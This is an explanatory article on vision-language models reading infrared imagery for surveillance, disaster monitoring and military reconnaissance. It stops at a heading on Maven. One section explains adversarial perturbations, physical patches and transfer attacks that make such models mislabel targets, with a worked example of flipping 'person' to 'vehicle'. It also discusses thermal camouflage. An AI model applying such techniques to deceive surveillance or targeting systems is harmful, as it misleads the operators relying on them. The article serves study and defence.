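# Vision-language models on infrared imagery in surveillance, disaster monitoring and military reconnaissance: uses and adversarial weaknesses

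## What does an infrared camera record, and what does a vision-language model add?

Infrared cameras record radiation with wavelengths longer than those of visible light. They can show people, vehicles and fires in the dark, and in some other conditions where an ordinary camera shows little, which makes them useful for surveillance, disaster monitoring and military reconnaissance. A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that relates images to text, so it can label a picture, describe it or answer questions about it. Researchers have begun to combine the two, so that an operator could ask in plain words whether anyone is standing on a flooded roof instead of searching the infrared image by eye. As with other image models, someone who can alter the picture, or the scene in front of the camera, can sometimes cause the model to make a mistake.

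### Reflected light and emitted heat

Infrared cameras produce two different kinds of image. A near-infrared camera records light just beyond visible red, which comes from the sun or a lamp and reflects off objects into the lens. NASA's *Infrared Waves* gives the television remote control as an everyday example of near-infrared light. A near-infrared image has shadows and surface detail, and looks rather like a black-and-white photograph with odd tones. A thermal camera records radiation that the objects themselves emit, so it can work in complete darkness, where a near-infrared camera needs a lamp.

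The wavelengths below follow NASA Earth Observatory's *Observing in Infrared*, in micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). Visible light ends at about 0.7.

| Band | Wavelength (µm) | Where the signal comes from | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared | 0.7–1.1 | Reflected light | Healthy plants bright, water dark |
| Shortwave infrared | 1.1–3 | Mostly reflected light; very hot things glow | Newly burned land, lava, active fires |
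| Mid-wave infrared | 3–5 | Emitted heat at night, mixed with sunlight by day | Fires, gas flares, sea temperature |
| Long-wave infrared | 8–15 | Mostly emitted heat, day and night | Land and water temperature, heat sources |

There is a gap between the last two bands because water vapour absorbs radiation between 5 and 8 µm (University of Northern British Columbia lecture slides, 2024), so a camera looking through any depth of air works on one side of the gap or the other. NASA uses "thermal infrared" only for the long-wave band, while the University of Twente's *Planck's law of radiation*, a reference page on remote sensing (observing the ground from aircraft, drones or satellites), gives the range of thermal sensing as 3 to 14 µm. The wider definition is more useful for cameras used to find people and fires, since emitted heat matters in both bands.

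Which band suits which target depends on temperature. Everything warmer than absolute zero radiates, and the hotter it is, the shorter the wavelength at which it radiates most. Wien's law gives the peak:

peak wavelength in µm = 2898 / *T*

where *T* is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). For a person, at about 300 K, the peak lies at 9.7 µm, well inside the long-wave band. For a fire at 1000 K it lies at 2.9 µm, just short of the mid-wave band. Cooler fires peak at longer wavelengths: EUMeTrain's *Remote fire detection*, a training module for users of European weather satellites, puts forest fires between 600 and 1000 K and points out that a body at 743 K peaks at 3.9 µm, which is a channel on the Meteosat satellites.

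Another reason for choosing that channel, besides the peak, is that radiation at short wavelengths rises much more steeply with temperature than radiation at long ones. By Planck's law, from which Wien's law follows, a surface at 1000 K emits about 30 times as much radiation as ground at 300 K at 10.8 µm, and about 5,600 times as much at 3.9 µm. If a fire covers a thousandth of the ground inside one satellite pixel, the pixel becomes about 3 per cent brighter in the long-wave channel and more than six times as bright in the mid-wave one. EUMeTrain describes a fire-detection method based on this effect, which compares the temperatures indicated by the two channels and treats a large difference as a sign of fire. The drawback of the mid-wave channel is that it also picks up reflected sunlight during the day.

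### Why thermal pictures look blank

A thermal camera records how much a surface radiates, which depends on its material as well as its temperature, so the camera measures temperature only indirectly. Emissivity is how strongly a surface radiates compared with an ideal radiator at the same temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cal Poly Humboldt's teaching page *Emissivity* lists water at 0.95, concrete at 0.92 and polished aluminium at 0.05. *Thermographic measurement techniques*, a manual from the camera maker FLIR, gives 0.97 to 0.98 for human skin.

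If we count only the radiation a surface emits, its apparent temperature is its true temperature multiplied by the fourth root of its emissivity. Dry soil at 300 K, with an emissivity of 0.92, therefore appears to be at 293.8 K. Polished aluminium at the same temperature would appear to be at about 142 K, or −131 °C. In practice no camera would show this, because a surface that emits poorly reflects well, and the metal also reflects radiation from the sky, the ground or a warm body nearby. Leslie's cube, a box of hot water whose sides have different coatings, is the classic demonstration of emissivity. All the sides are equally hot, but the shiny ones look colder. IRed's *What is emissivity?* shows a version in which a strip of electrical tape stuck to the shiny side appears bright against it, although nobody has heated the tape. Someone who wants to mislead a thermal camera can therefore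 change how an object looks by changing its surface.

Most natural and painted surfaces have high emissivity, and this produces the flat, ghostly look of thermal pictures. Bao, Jape and colleagues (2023), in *Why are thermal images blurry*, compare the effect to a glowing light bulb. While the bulb is lit, its own light drowns the light that its surface reflects, and nobody can read the writing on the glass. Once it is off, the writing reappears. Objects at everyday temperatures glow in the thermal infrared all the time, and there is no way of switching them off. In symbols, the signal *S* from a surface at temperature *T* is

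*S* = *e* · *B*(*T*) + (1 − *e*) · *X*

where *e* is the emissivity, *B*(*T*) is what an ideal radiator would emit at that temperature, and *X* is the radiation that arrives from the surroundings. Folds, wrinkles and grain show up in *X*, because the tilt of each bit of surface decides how much sky and how much ground it faces. For skin, *X* enters with a weight of only 2 or 3 per cent.

A sharper sensor alone would not restore the texture missing from thermal images, although thermal cameras do tend to have fewer pixels and more noise than ordinary ones. Bao and colleagues simulated a visible-light camera and a thermal camera with the same resolution and noise, and snow, grass and sand kept their texture in visible light but lost it in the thermal picture. Software cannot reliably recover the texture from an ordinary thermal image either, because the image holds one number per pixel, and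 infinitely many combinations of temperature, emissivity and texture produce the same number. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect*, did recover facial expressions in complete darkness, but they used an imaging spectrometer that measured many wavelengths at each pixel, set at its shortest focusing distance. On their conventional thermal pictures of the same faces, standard software for fitting a mesh to a face failed or drifted.

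Thermal images also lose the visible colours of objects. FLIR's manual lists oil paint with an emissivity above 0.9 whatever its colour, so a red panel and a blue one at the same temperature look alike, and lettering in one paint on another may disappear (unless the sun has warmed the darker paint more). Software adds the familiar colours of thermal pictures afterwards by assigning a colour to each level of signal. Some greyscale displays show hot things as white and others show them as black, and weather services often invert their images so that cold clouds look bright. Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026) observe in *ThermEval* that public collections of thermal images seldom include the raw measurements and mostly supply false-colour pictures, which have become the usual input for models. Two pictures with the same heat information but different colour schemes can look entirely different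 to a model trained on photographs.

The vision-language models that people apply to infrared images are usually general-purpose ones trained mainly on colour photographs, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Valid evidence in a thermal image consists of relative brightness, the outline of a warm shape and its contrast with the background. Much of what a model learned about colour and fine texture therefore doesn't apply, though developers can adapt the model with further training on infrared images.

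### From picture to words

Before VLMs, the standard tool for finding objects in infrared images was the closed-set detector. Its developers fix a list of object types, such as person, car and bicycle, and train the model on images in which people have marked every example. The detector draws a box around each object it finds, with a label and a confidence score. A detector trained on this list cannot report a collapsed bridge. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) set out to remove this restriction in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, noting that every new concept requires a new set of labelled images.

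Radford and colleagues built CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a piece of text. They trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each step, the model was trained to match the images in a large batch with their texts. This pulled the embeddings of matching pairs towards the same direction and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings agree. It is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

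A CLIP-style model can label a new picture without further training. The user supplies candidate labels, the model embeds them, and it chooses the label whose embedding is closest to the picture's. In an example with invented but realistic figures, the model compares a thermal picture of a lone walker with three labels. It multiplies the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and each label's embedding by a fixed factor, here 100 (the ceiling that Radford and colleagues set), and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

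| Candidate text | Cosine similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "an infrared photo of a person" | 0.27 | 88.0% |
| "an infrared photo of a vehicle" | 0.25 | 11.9% |
| "an infrared photo of a fire" | 0.20 | 0.1% |

A difference of two hundredths between cosines has produced a high probability for one label. The probabilities are also relative to the list, so if the picture showed a deer, the three would still add up to 1 and one label would still score highest. The wording of the labels also affects the result. Radford and colleagues found that full phrases such as "A photo of a {label}." generally worked better than bare nouns, and that for satellite images it helped to mention in the text that they were satellite photos. Users can change the list by typing new phrases, which makes these models much more convenient than a detector, but a plain CLIP-style model gives one result for the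 whole picture and does not mark where the object is.

A generative VLM produces sentences. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how designs have gradually converged on connecting an existing image encoder to an existing language model. Pathak and Han explain the steps in *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). The image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and computes a set of features for each. A projector then converts these features into visual tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question form a single sequence, which the language model continues one token at a time to produce an answer.

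*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes LLaVA, an early open model of this kind, which uses only a single trainable matrix to connect CLIP's image encoder to an existing chat model called Vicuna. A later version replaces the matrix with a small neural network. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), training begins with the image encoder and language model frozen, so only the connecting part, called the projector, changes as it learns from captioned pictures.

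Such a model can write a caption or answer questions about an image in words (visual question answering, or VQA) without being given a list of labels. The language model receives the encoder's features rather than the pixels, so if the features for a warm blob resemble those of a dog, it has little to correct them with except its knowledge of what is usual in such scenes. A reviewer can count a detector's errors, such as a missed person or a box drawn where there is no one. A generative VLM can instead produce a fluent paragraph in which one detail is wrong.

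### The vocabulary of adversarial attacks

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an image chosen to make a model err. In the usual digital form the attacker starts from an image *x* with the correct answer *y* and searches for the change *δ* that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with no pixel of *δ* larger than *ε*

Here *f* is the model and *L* measures how wrong its output is. In the example of the walker, the attacker would look for a change that lowers the cosine with "person" and raises the cosine with "vehicle". A shift of slightly more than 0.01 in each would change the model's answer from "person" to "vehicle".

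The limit *ε* is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. A budget of 8 is about 3 per cent of that scale, which people rarely notice in a photograph. In a thermal picture whose grey levels span 40 degrees evenly, it corresponds to a temperature change of about 1.3 degrees.

An *adversarial patch* is a perturbation that covers only a small area, where the attacker can change the pixels by any amount. It can be added to the image file or placed in the scene as a physical object. A physical patch can affect a thermal image only through temperature, emissivity or reflection, the terms in the equation above. A printed colour pattern with uniform emissivity and temperature would therefore not show up in the image.

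A perturbation or patch is *universal* if the attacker reuses it on many images without recomputing it. This suits an attacker who cannot know in advance what the camera will record, because computing a perturbation for a single image requires having that image first.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the output, while one with *black-box* access can at most submit images and read the answers. Black-box attackers often prepare an attack on a *surrogate*, a model they do have access to, and hope that it works on the real target. An attack *transfers* if it works on a model it wasn't prepared for. Attacks may transfer between VLMs because many of them share parts. Pathak and Han name the encoders CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular choices. Experiments are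 still needed to show whether a given attack transfers.

The *attack success rate* is the share of images on which an attack produces the error being counted. Studies count different errors, such as a person the detector misses, a wrong label, or a caption that departs from the original. They also differ in which images they include. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then an attack makes 40 of those answers wrong, while the 20 that were already wrong stay wrong. The reported success rate is 50 per cent if a study includes only the questions the model first answered correctly, but 60 per cent if it counts every wrong answer under attack, including the 20 that were wrong before.

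## When does infrared show what visible light hides, and when does it fail?

A vision-language model can only describe what the camera has recorded. A thermal camera shows a person or a fire if enough of their radiation reaches the lens and if that radiation differs from the background's. Darkness alone affects neither condition. Smoke and fog mostly weaken the radiation before it reaches the lens, while thermal camouflage is meant to remove the difference from the background.

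### Night

A thermal camera needs no lamp at night, so it gives off no light that someone could notice. A near-infrared camera does need a light source, but it can work well with one. In *Optical sensing during low visibility conditions*, Steinvall, Svedbrand and Svensson (2019) pointed cameras for most of the usual wavelength bands at test boards 0.5, 1 and 2 km away. A near-infrared camera with a laser gave the best results when there was little daylight, but in full daylight the sun overpowered the laser.

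Thermal cameras measure temperature differences much better than absolute temperatures. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (Burke, Rashman and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical sensitivity of 0.05 °C between pixels, while many off-the-shelf cameras can be wrong by 5 °C about absolute temperature. The image therefore depends on contrast, which changes during the day because materials warm and cool at different rates. For example, a person whose clothing stays at 25 °C looks bright at dawn, when the ground is at 10 °C, and dark but still fairly easy to find at midday, when the ground is at 40 °C. (25 °C is the middle of the 20 to 30 °C range that Burke and colleagues give for body surfaces; the other temperatures here and below are invented.) At some point in the morning, and again in the evening, the ground passes through 25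 °C and the person fades into it, which is called thermal crossover. The effect lasts longer than the moment of equal temperature because real ground is uneven. If stones and bare soil are four or five degrees warmer than grass, a person two degrees warmer than the average ground is hard to distinguish from the other warm patches.

Burke and colleagues flew a drone twice over the same terrain on one September morning, at a height of 15 m. Five people stand out clearly in the image from 08:00. By 09:30 the ground had warmed, and the researchers added arrows to that image to show where three people were. This suggests that people can become harder to see within an hour and a half as the ground warms, though a single pair of flights can't show how often this happens.

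The evening crossing is probably the more troublesome of the two for guarding a building. Security Magazine describes an asphalt car park that heats up all day, then cools to nearly the body temperature of an intruder, who no longer stands out against it. The article treats this as a problem with older cameras that better image processing has solved. Processing can amplify a difference of a tenth of a degree enough for an operator to notice, but it cannot create a difference where two surfaces radiate equally.

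Crossover is at least partly predictable. Burke and colleagues used eleven years of four-times-daily satellite measurements of ground temperature to estimate the best hour for a flight at a given place and season. Cold months and cold hours are better for flying, and an overcast sky extends the useful period by slowing the heating of the ground. The satellite data have a resolution of one square kilometre, which is too coarse to show a single hot rock. Polarisation, the direction in which the waves oscillate, may also help during crossover, since it depends on the smoothness and tilt of a surface as well as its temperature. *Comparison of the Inversion Periods*, by Felton, Gurton and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, compared the times at which ordinary and polarimetric long-wave images had the least contrast, using recordings made over several days.

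Distance also limits what infrared can show, both day and night. With a common drone camera of 640 by 512 pixels and a 45° lens, an object one metre long covers ten pixels from a height of 81.5 m, about the size at which Burke and colleagues consider a temperature reading reliable. From further away, more of the object's pixels also contain background, and each records roughly the average temperature of what it covers. A pixel filled 30 per cent by an animal at 20 °C and 70 per cent by ground at 5 °C reads 9.5 °C. The camera may still detect the animal, but not its shape. Isolated trees often stay warmer than the ground overnight, and at low resolution an analyst can mistake them for vehicles.

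### Smoke

Whether smoke blocks a view depends on the size of its particles relative to the wavelength. The usual measure is the size parameter

*x* = 2π*r* / *λ*

where *r* is the radius of the particle and *λ* the wavelength. For a fine smoke particle with a radius of 0.15 µm, *x* is 1.7 in green light and about 0.09 at 10 µm. Once *x* is well below 1, scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so such a particle scatters roughly 39 times less at 10 µm than at 4 µm, if its optical properties stay the same. Absorption falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the wavelength, and black soot can therefore still dim a thermal image when hardly any scattering is left.

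*A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) rates long-wave cameras above mid-wave ones when the air contains smoke or other particles, and says this is why they are usually preferred for surveillance. At ranges of 10 km or more, however, mid-wave radiation gets through the air better in most conditions. *HAPS Communication Networks* (2025), a survey of high-altitude platforms that communicate by laser, reports that dust, fog and smoke scatter much less mid-infrared than near-infrared light.

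It is harder to say how far a thermal camera can see through smoke. The camera maker Infiniti Optics, in *Long Range 15km See Through Smoke/Haze Thermal Infrared*, filmed a mountain 15 km away through wildfire smoke in British Columbia, using visible, near-infrared, mid-wave and long-wave cameras at the same time. The company says near-infrared helped with some smoke, but less than a thermal camera. This is a seller's demonstration on one day, and a mountain is a far larger target than a person. Baydemir (2026), in *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures*, reviewed research on detecting and fighting wildfires and concluded that thermal cameras generally see through smoke better than visible ones. The same review criticises laboratory tests and controlled burns for their limited realism. The advantage of thermal cameras in smoke therefore seems well supported,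 but its size in a particular fire is uncertain.

Close to the flames, the smoke itself is hot and emits radiation. If a fraction *t* of an object's radiation gets through and the smoke absorbs the rest, the camera receives

*t* · *B*(object) + (1 − *t*) · *B*(smoke)

where *B* is the radiation that each would emit as an ideal radiator. The second term is nearly the same for the object and for the background behind the same smoke, so the contrast between them shrinks to the fraction *t*. If half the radiation gets through, a difference of 10 °C looks like one of about 5 °C. Uneven smoke makes matters worse, because its own warm and cool patches appear in the picture. Coarse ash and drifting steam also contain particles large enough to scatter long-wave radiation.

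Even when the view is clear, hot surfaces can be mistaken for fires or animals. Baydemir lists confusion with hot surfaces, along with thermal crossover, among the physical causes of failure in wildfire detection. Burke and colleagues mention rocks that warm up during the day and look like animals. Comparing two infrared channels helps distinguish fires from hot surfaces. In the earlier example, where a 1000 K fire covers a thousandth of a satellite pixel and the surrounding ground is at 27 °C, the long-wave channel would read about 29 °C and the mid-wave channel about 81 °C. A rock face at a uniform 60 °C that filled the pixel would read about 60 °C in both. The comparison works best at night, when no reflected sunlight raises the mid-wave reading.

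Radar offers a more independent check because its waves are far longer than any smoke particle. Ladstaedter (2023) tested a radar in hot smoke in an Austrian railway tunnel, alongside a video camera, a 1.5 µm laser scanner and a long-wave thermal camera, to help choose sensors for robots that fight tunnel fires. Radar can find an obstacle or a person behind smoke but does not show whether anything is hot.

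### Fog

Fog droplets are much larger than most smoke particles, and many are about as large as the wavelengths a thermal camera uses. A fog weakens a beam according to the attenuation law

*I* = *I*₀ · exp(−*k* · *d*)

where *I*₀ is the intensity at the start, *I* the intensity after a distance *d*, and *k* the attenuation coefficient of that fog at that wavelength. The coefficient is a sum over all the droplets in a unit of air. Each droplet contributes its cross-section, π*r*², multiplied by an efficiency factor that depends on the size parameter *x*. For droplets much larger than the wavelength the factor settles near 2, and for much smaller ones it is close to zero. A droplet with a radius of 1 µm therefore obstructs red light but hardly affects radiation at 10 µm, while a droplet ten times as large obstructs both.

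In *Simultaneous Measurement of Laser Extinction in Warm Fog*, Munis and Delaney (1975) tested this for the US Army by sending laser beams of different wavelengths through the same artificial fog at the same time. The table shows results for two of their fogs. The last column is calculated from the law, using a common definition of visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of the light remains (*d* = 3.0 / *k*).

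| Droplets per cm³ | Wavelength | *k* (per metre) | Share left after 4 m | Distance at which 5% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | 0.63 µm (red) | 0.510 | 13% | 5.9 m |
| 227 | 10.6 µm (long-wave) | 0.194 | 46% | 15.4 m |
| 41 | 0.63 µm (red) | 0.053 | 81% | 57 m |
| 41 | 10.6 µm (long-wave) | 0.050 | 82% | 60 m |

For the first row, exp(−0.510 × 4) = exp(−2.04) = 0.13. The long-wave beam reaches 2.6 times as far as the red one in the thicker fog, but gains almost nothing in the thinner fog. The number of droplets does not explain this unexpected difference. A third fog, with 68 droplets per cubic centimetre, let through 93 per cent of the red light, more than the fog with only 41, presumably because its droplets were smaller.

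A shorter infrared wavelength did not help in the chamber. At 1.15 µm, just over 2 per cent of the beam got through the thickest fog in the table. Munis and Delaney suspected that water vapour was absorbing the beam, although they cite older measurements that disagree with theirs.

Calculations that assume only small droplets can greatly overestimate how far thermal radiation travels through fog. Burke and colleagues calculated that thick fog removes half the visible light within about a metre, while thermal radiation travels 10,000 m before it loses half. Their visible figure is similar to the one for Munis and Delaney's thicker fog, but their thermal figure implies an attenuation coefficient about 2,800 times lower than the one measured in that fog. They note that larger droplets may reduce data quality and that modelling them was beyond the scope of their paper.

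Natural fogs vary as much as the artificial ones. *An Analysis of Infrared and Visible Atmospheric Extinction Measurements in Europe* (Shields, 1981) uses hourly NATO measurements from an air base in the Netherlands, covering two summers and one winter. In damp air with visibility below 3 km, the particles and droplets had a median infrared extinction coefficient of about 0.1 per kilometre. At that level, about 90 per cent of the infrared radiation remains after 1 km, not counting absorption by gases, compared with at most 37 per cent of visible light. In roughly a tenth of these cases, though, the infrared coefficient was above 1 per kilometre, which could remove much or all of infrared's advantage.

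The type of fog may be part of the explanation. Radiation fog forms when the ground cools on a clear night, and it normally has small droplets. Advection fog forms when moist air drifts over a colder surface, and its larger droplets normally weaken infrared nearly as much as visible light. Shields could not separate the two types in the Dutch data and offers this only as a possible cause. The infrared losses also changed faster than the visible ones within the same spell of mist. An operator therefore cannot tell from visibility alone how well the thermal camera is working, and may have to check again within the hour.

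*Simulation of infrared detection range at fog conditions for Enhanced Vision Systems* (Beier and Gemperlein, 2004) modelled landing approaches for the German Aerospace Center, using civil aviation's standard visibility categories. FLIR's *Can Thermal Imaging See Through Fog and Rain?* reports the results. At a visual range of 1,220 m, mid-wave and long-wave thermal cameras both saw significantly further than the eye. At 610 m, the long-wave camera saw about four times as far as the eye, but the mid-wave camera saw not much further. At about 300 m or less, there was virtually no difference between the cameras and the eye. Sea fog was always the worst case because its particles are larger. These are simulations, and FLIR has a commercial interest in presenting them well, but field tests by Steinvall and colleagues gave similar results. Longer wavelengths did better in haze and small-particle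 fog, while wavelength made little difference in dense fog, rain or snow. *Free-space optical links for space communication networks* (2020) puts the loss for laser beams in thick fog near the ground at 300 decibels per kilometre or more, which leaves a thousandth of the light or less after 100 m.

Even where infrared and visible light are attenuated equally, a thermal camera can have a small advantage because it detects weak contrast. The German simulation assumed a target 10 °C warmer than its background and a camera that can detect a difference of 0.15 °C. The camera would therefore still detect the target when the contrast had fallen to 1.5 per cent of its original value, at a distance of 4.2 / *k*. That is 1.4 times the visibility defined above, which is 3.0 / *k*.

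*Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions* (Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues, 2022) reports a gain of about this order at very short range, measured with real cameras. Heated plates, a pedestrian and an electric car stood in a fog chamber, 10 to 25 m from four long-wave cameras. People watching recordings from the two cameras with the narrowest view could make out the pedestrian at 25 m once visibility reached 15 or 16 m. YOLO, a closed-set detector trained on colour photographs, found the pedestrian in at least 90 per cent of the images from these two cameras once visibility reached 13 or 14 m. It needed 21 to 31 m for the car, which was parked and close to air temperature. With the widest lens, it never reached 90 per cent for either the pedestrian or the car. Some of the researchers worked for the cameras' manufacturer, and the chamber was too short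 to show the cameras' maximum range in thinner fog.

The heated plates also showed that fog adds its own thermal radiation to the image. In the densest fog, all four plates faded to the same grey, close to the normal brightness of the 40 °C plate, and that plate lost the most contrast in fog generally. This is a form of thermal crossover in which the plate matches the fog rather than the ground. When a drone flies through cold, moist air, condensation can also form on the lens and spoil the image, because thermal radiation does not travel far through liquid water. *Vista and View in the Infrared* (Gemperlein and Beier, 2001) describes a system for landing aircraft that combines infrared images with millimetre-wave radar, which fog affects far less.

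### Camouflage

Ordinary camouflage copies the colours and patterns of the surroundings, which a thermal camera does not record. A green vehicle among green trees still shows up if its engine is warm. According to a Kyiv Post article on thermal imaging at the front, anything warmer or cooler than its background is visible, however well it is camouflaged. Vegetation is a partial exception, because leaves block thermal radiation as well as light. A few branches only blend with the person behind them in the image's pixels, but dense foliage can hide someone completely.

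To hide from a thermal camera, a covering has to look as warm as whatever is around it. One method is to lower the emissivity of the outer surface. The fourth-root rule for apparent temperature follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, by which total radiation rises with the fourth power of the temperature in kelvin. With reflections included, the rule becomes approximately

*T*ₐ = [*e* · *T*⁴ + (1 − *e*) · *T*ₛ⁴]^(1/4)

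where *e* and *T* are the emissivity and true temperature of the surface, as before, and *T*ₛ is the temperature of the surroundings that it reflects. Consider a sheet at 30 °C (303 K) with an emissivity of 0.5. Its own emission would make it look like −18 °C. If it reflects trees at 10 °C, it looks like 20 °C, so the reflection has cancelled most of the effect. If it reflects a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −33 °C, it looks like 4 °C. On ground at 10 °C, the same sheet is ten degrees too warm under the trees and six degrees too cold under the open sky. (A real camera records only part of the spectrum, so the exact values would differ.)

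The other method is insulation, which keeps the outer surface near the temperature of the air. A net that hangs clear of a vehicle works in a similar way, since air can carry heat away underneath, and it also breaks up the outline. But insulation does not remove heat. A person gives off about 100 watts at rest and much more when running, and this heat either builds up inside the covering or leaves through the openings. In The Blaze's article *Thermal shielding the latest tactic to survive today's drone-swarmed battlefields*, a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology organisation, says that a cloak it has supplied since 2023 works indefinitely as long as the wearer "moves very slowly". The cloak is therefore mainly useful to snipers, slow-moving scouts and soldiers at observation posts.

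Both sides in Ukraine use thermal-camouflage clothing, but most claims about its performance come from those who make or promote it. In *Ukrainian invisibility cloak will cover soldiers from thermal imagery*, Culverwell (2023) reported that Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had announced field tests of a cloak. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops ‘Anti-Thermal’ Poncho* describes a separate defence ministry project that was testing samples in five fabrics. *Ukrainian Military Introduces Thermal-Camouflage Poncho to Counter Infrared Surveillance*, from iHLS, covers a poncho shown at a 2025 exhibition and lists its protection distances as up to 100 m in forest and 250 m elsewhere. On the Russian side, the manufacturer HiderX said about 600 of its suits were in use, according to The Blaze. None of these reports includes a measured contrast against a known background.

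The evidence of failures is better. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s anti-drone cloaks are useless* (2025) describes Russian coats and blankets that formed cold spots against warmer ground, much like the sheet under the open sky in the example above. In drone footage from the Lyman area, soldiers wearing them were clearly visible. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British Army colonel, said that the contrast made the wearers easier to pick out. Litnarovych's *How Russia’s $47 Anti-Drone Gear Makes Its Troops More Visible, Not Less* reports the same failure, but both articles draw on a report in The Telegraph and on material from the Ukrainian brigade that attacked the soldiers, so they are hardly independent. The footage shows that the cloaks can fail badly, but not how often they work, because it includes only people whom a drone operator found.

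*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says the effect of the painted stripes depends on how an opponent combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint is used with thermal camouflage. A covering that matches its surroundings in one band may not match them in another. Shortwave infrared could expose some coverings, because materials of the same visible colour can reflect it differently. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026) reports such an advantage for objects with low contrast in colour images, but these were in road traffic and not deliberately camouflaged. The side being observed may also set out heated decoys to mislead thermal cameras.

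The table summarizes the four settings. The sensors in the last column also have weaknesses, and they are most useful where these differ from the thermal camera's.

| Setting | What infrared adds | What defeats it | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Warm people, vehicles and fires without a lamp | Thermal crossover; too few pixels at long range | Near-infrared camera with its own light; radar |
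| Smoke | Often a view through fine smoke, and the position of the heat | Hot or sooty smoke, coarse ash; hot surfaces that are not burning | A second infrared band; radar for obstacles |
| Fog | Longer range in haze and small-droplet fog | Large droplets, dense fog, rain, a wet lens | Millimetre-wave radar |
| Camouflage | Differences in temperature and emissivity behind matching colours | Insulation, low emissivity that suits the surroundings, dense foliage | Shortwave infrared or visible camera by day; radar |

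## Where are these systems in use, and how much of that is a vision-language model?

None of the systems below is publicly documented as being in real use, taking infrared images, and passing those images to a model that relates them to text. A system would have to meet all three conditions to support the common claim that vision-language models are increasingly deployed on infrared imagery in security-critical settings. Armies and border agencies do use AI on infrared video, but the systems they have described mostly detect particular kinds of object, such as boats, people or drones. Language models are also in military use, at least in the United States, where the published examples involve questions about objects that a detector has already found.

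Announcements often leave it unclear how far a system has developed. In this section, a system is "fielded" if people use it in their regular work, "on trial" if its intended users have tried a prototype, "announced" if someone has offered or ordered it, and "research" if only its developers have run it.

### Recognising targets from the air

The US Army's Aided Target Recognition software searches video for possible targets and shows them to a soldier. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a prototype for small drones that soldiers of the 1st Armored Division tried at Fort Irwin in California. Until then, they had watched the drone's video themselves, often for long periods. Without further human input, the prototype took off, flew to an area, searched it and sent back the targets it detected, which appeared on a map on devices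 the soldiers already carried. The programme's lead, Mathew Wilson, said at the time that the technology had "not yet been fielded".

By December 2026 the Army had also tested such software in the Middle East, to help troops shoot down small incoming drones. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Army tests AI-powered targeting system to counter drones in Middle East* (2026), the software analyses feeds from existing optical and infrared sensors on compact, low-power computers near the front. Radar still provides the longer-range warning. An engineer on the programme said that even the Army's air-defence specialists had struggled in exercises to track several drones at once without AI. The Army calls the soldiers' feedback positive but has given no detection or false-alarm rates. It describes the system as a prototype, so this counts as a trial on infrared imagery, though one with operational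 units.

The Army has not named the type of model. It says the algorithms learned from extensive observations of drones in flight, which suggests a closed-set detector. That would suit the task, because a gunner needs the drone's position many times a second and has little use for a description. If a model took two seconds to write a sentence, a drone flying at 30 metres per second would travel 60 metres in that time.

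Both sides in Ukraine were using AI to identify targets in images by the end of 2024, according to Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024). A Ukrainian tool called Vezha now spots targets automatically in roughly 50,000 drone video streams, according to *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. Vezha is clearly in use, and some of those streams presumably come from thermal cameras, since drones also fly at night, but spotting targets does not require a VLM. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds real progress in partial autonomy, but humans are still critical in decisions to attack.

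The American company Enabled Intelligence offers half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage, about 57 years of video, to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The footage is offered for training AI models, so its size is not evidence of a much larger deployment. A sample picture shows labelled thermal video, so at least part of the collection is infrared. The labels cover aerial object detection, vehicle classification and activity on the ground, which is what a developer needs to train a detector. A developer could also turn the labels into sentences and train a VLM on them, but the company's chief executive, Peter Kant, did not name its defence customers, and nobody has said publicly which models will use the data.

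Hours of footage are also a poor measure of training data, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a well-chosen selection can be more useful for training than a far longer recording. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes Avengers Labs, a platform where Ukraine's Defence Ministry lets companies train models on battlefield footage. At 30 frames per second, five million frames would fill only 46 hours. DefenseScoop gives no count of labelled frames for the American collection.

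Zhang and Chen (2026) describe a similar use of AI in *人工智能赋能无人侦察机发展* ("AI empowers the development of reconnaissance drones"), an article in the Chinese military's newspaper. The drones they describe combine visible, infrared and electromagnetic sensing, and can classify targets and rank threats by themselves. The article does not mention language models. It is a general survey, so it gives little information about what any particular Chinese unit has.

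### Maven and the use of language

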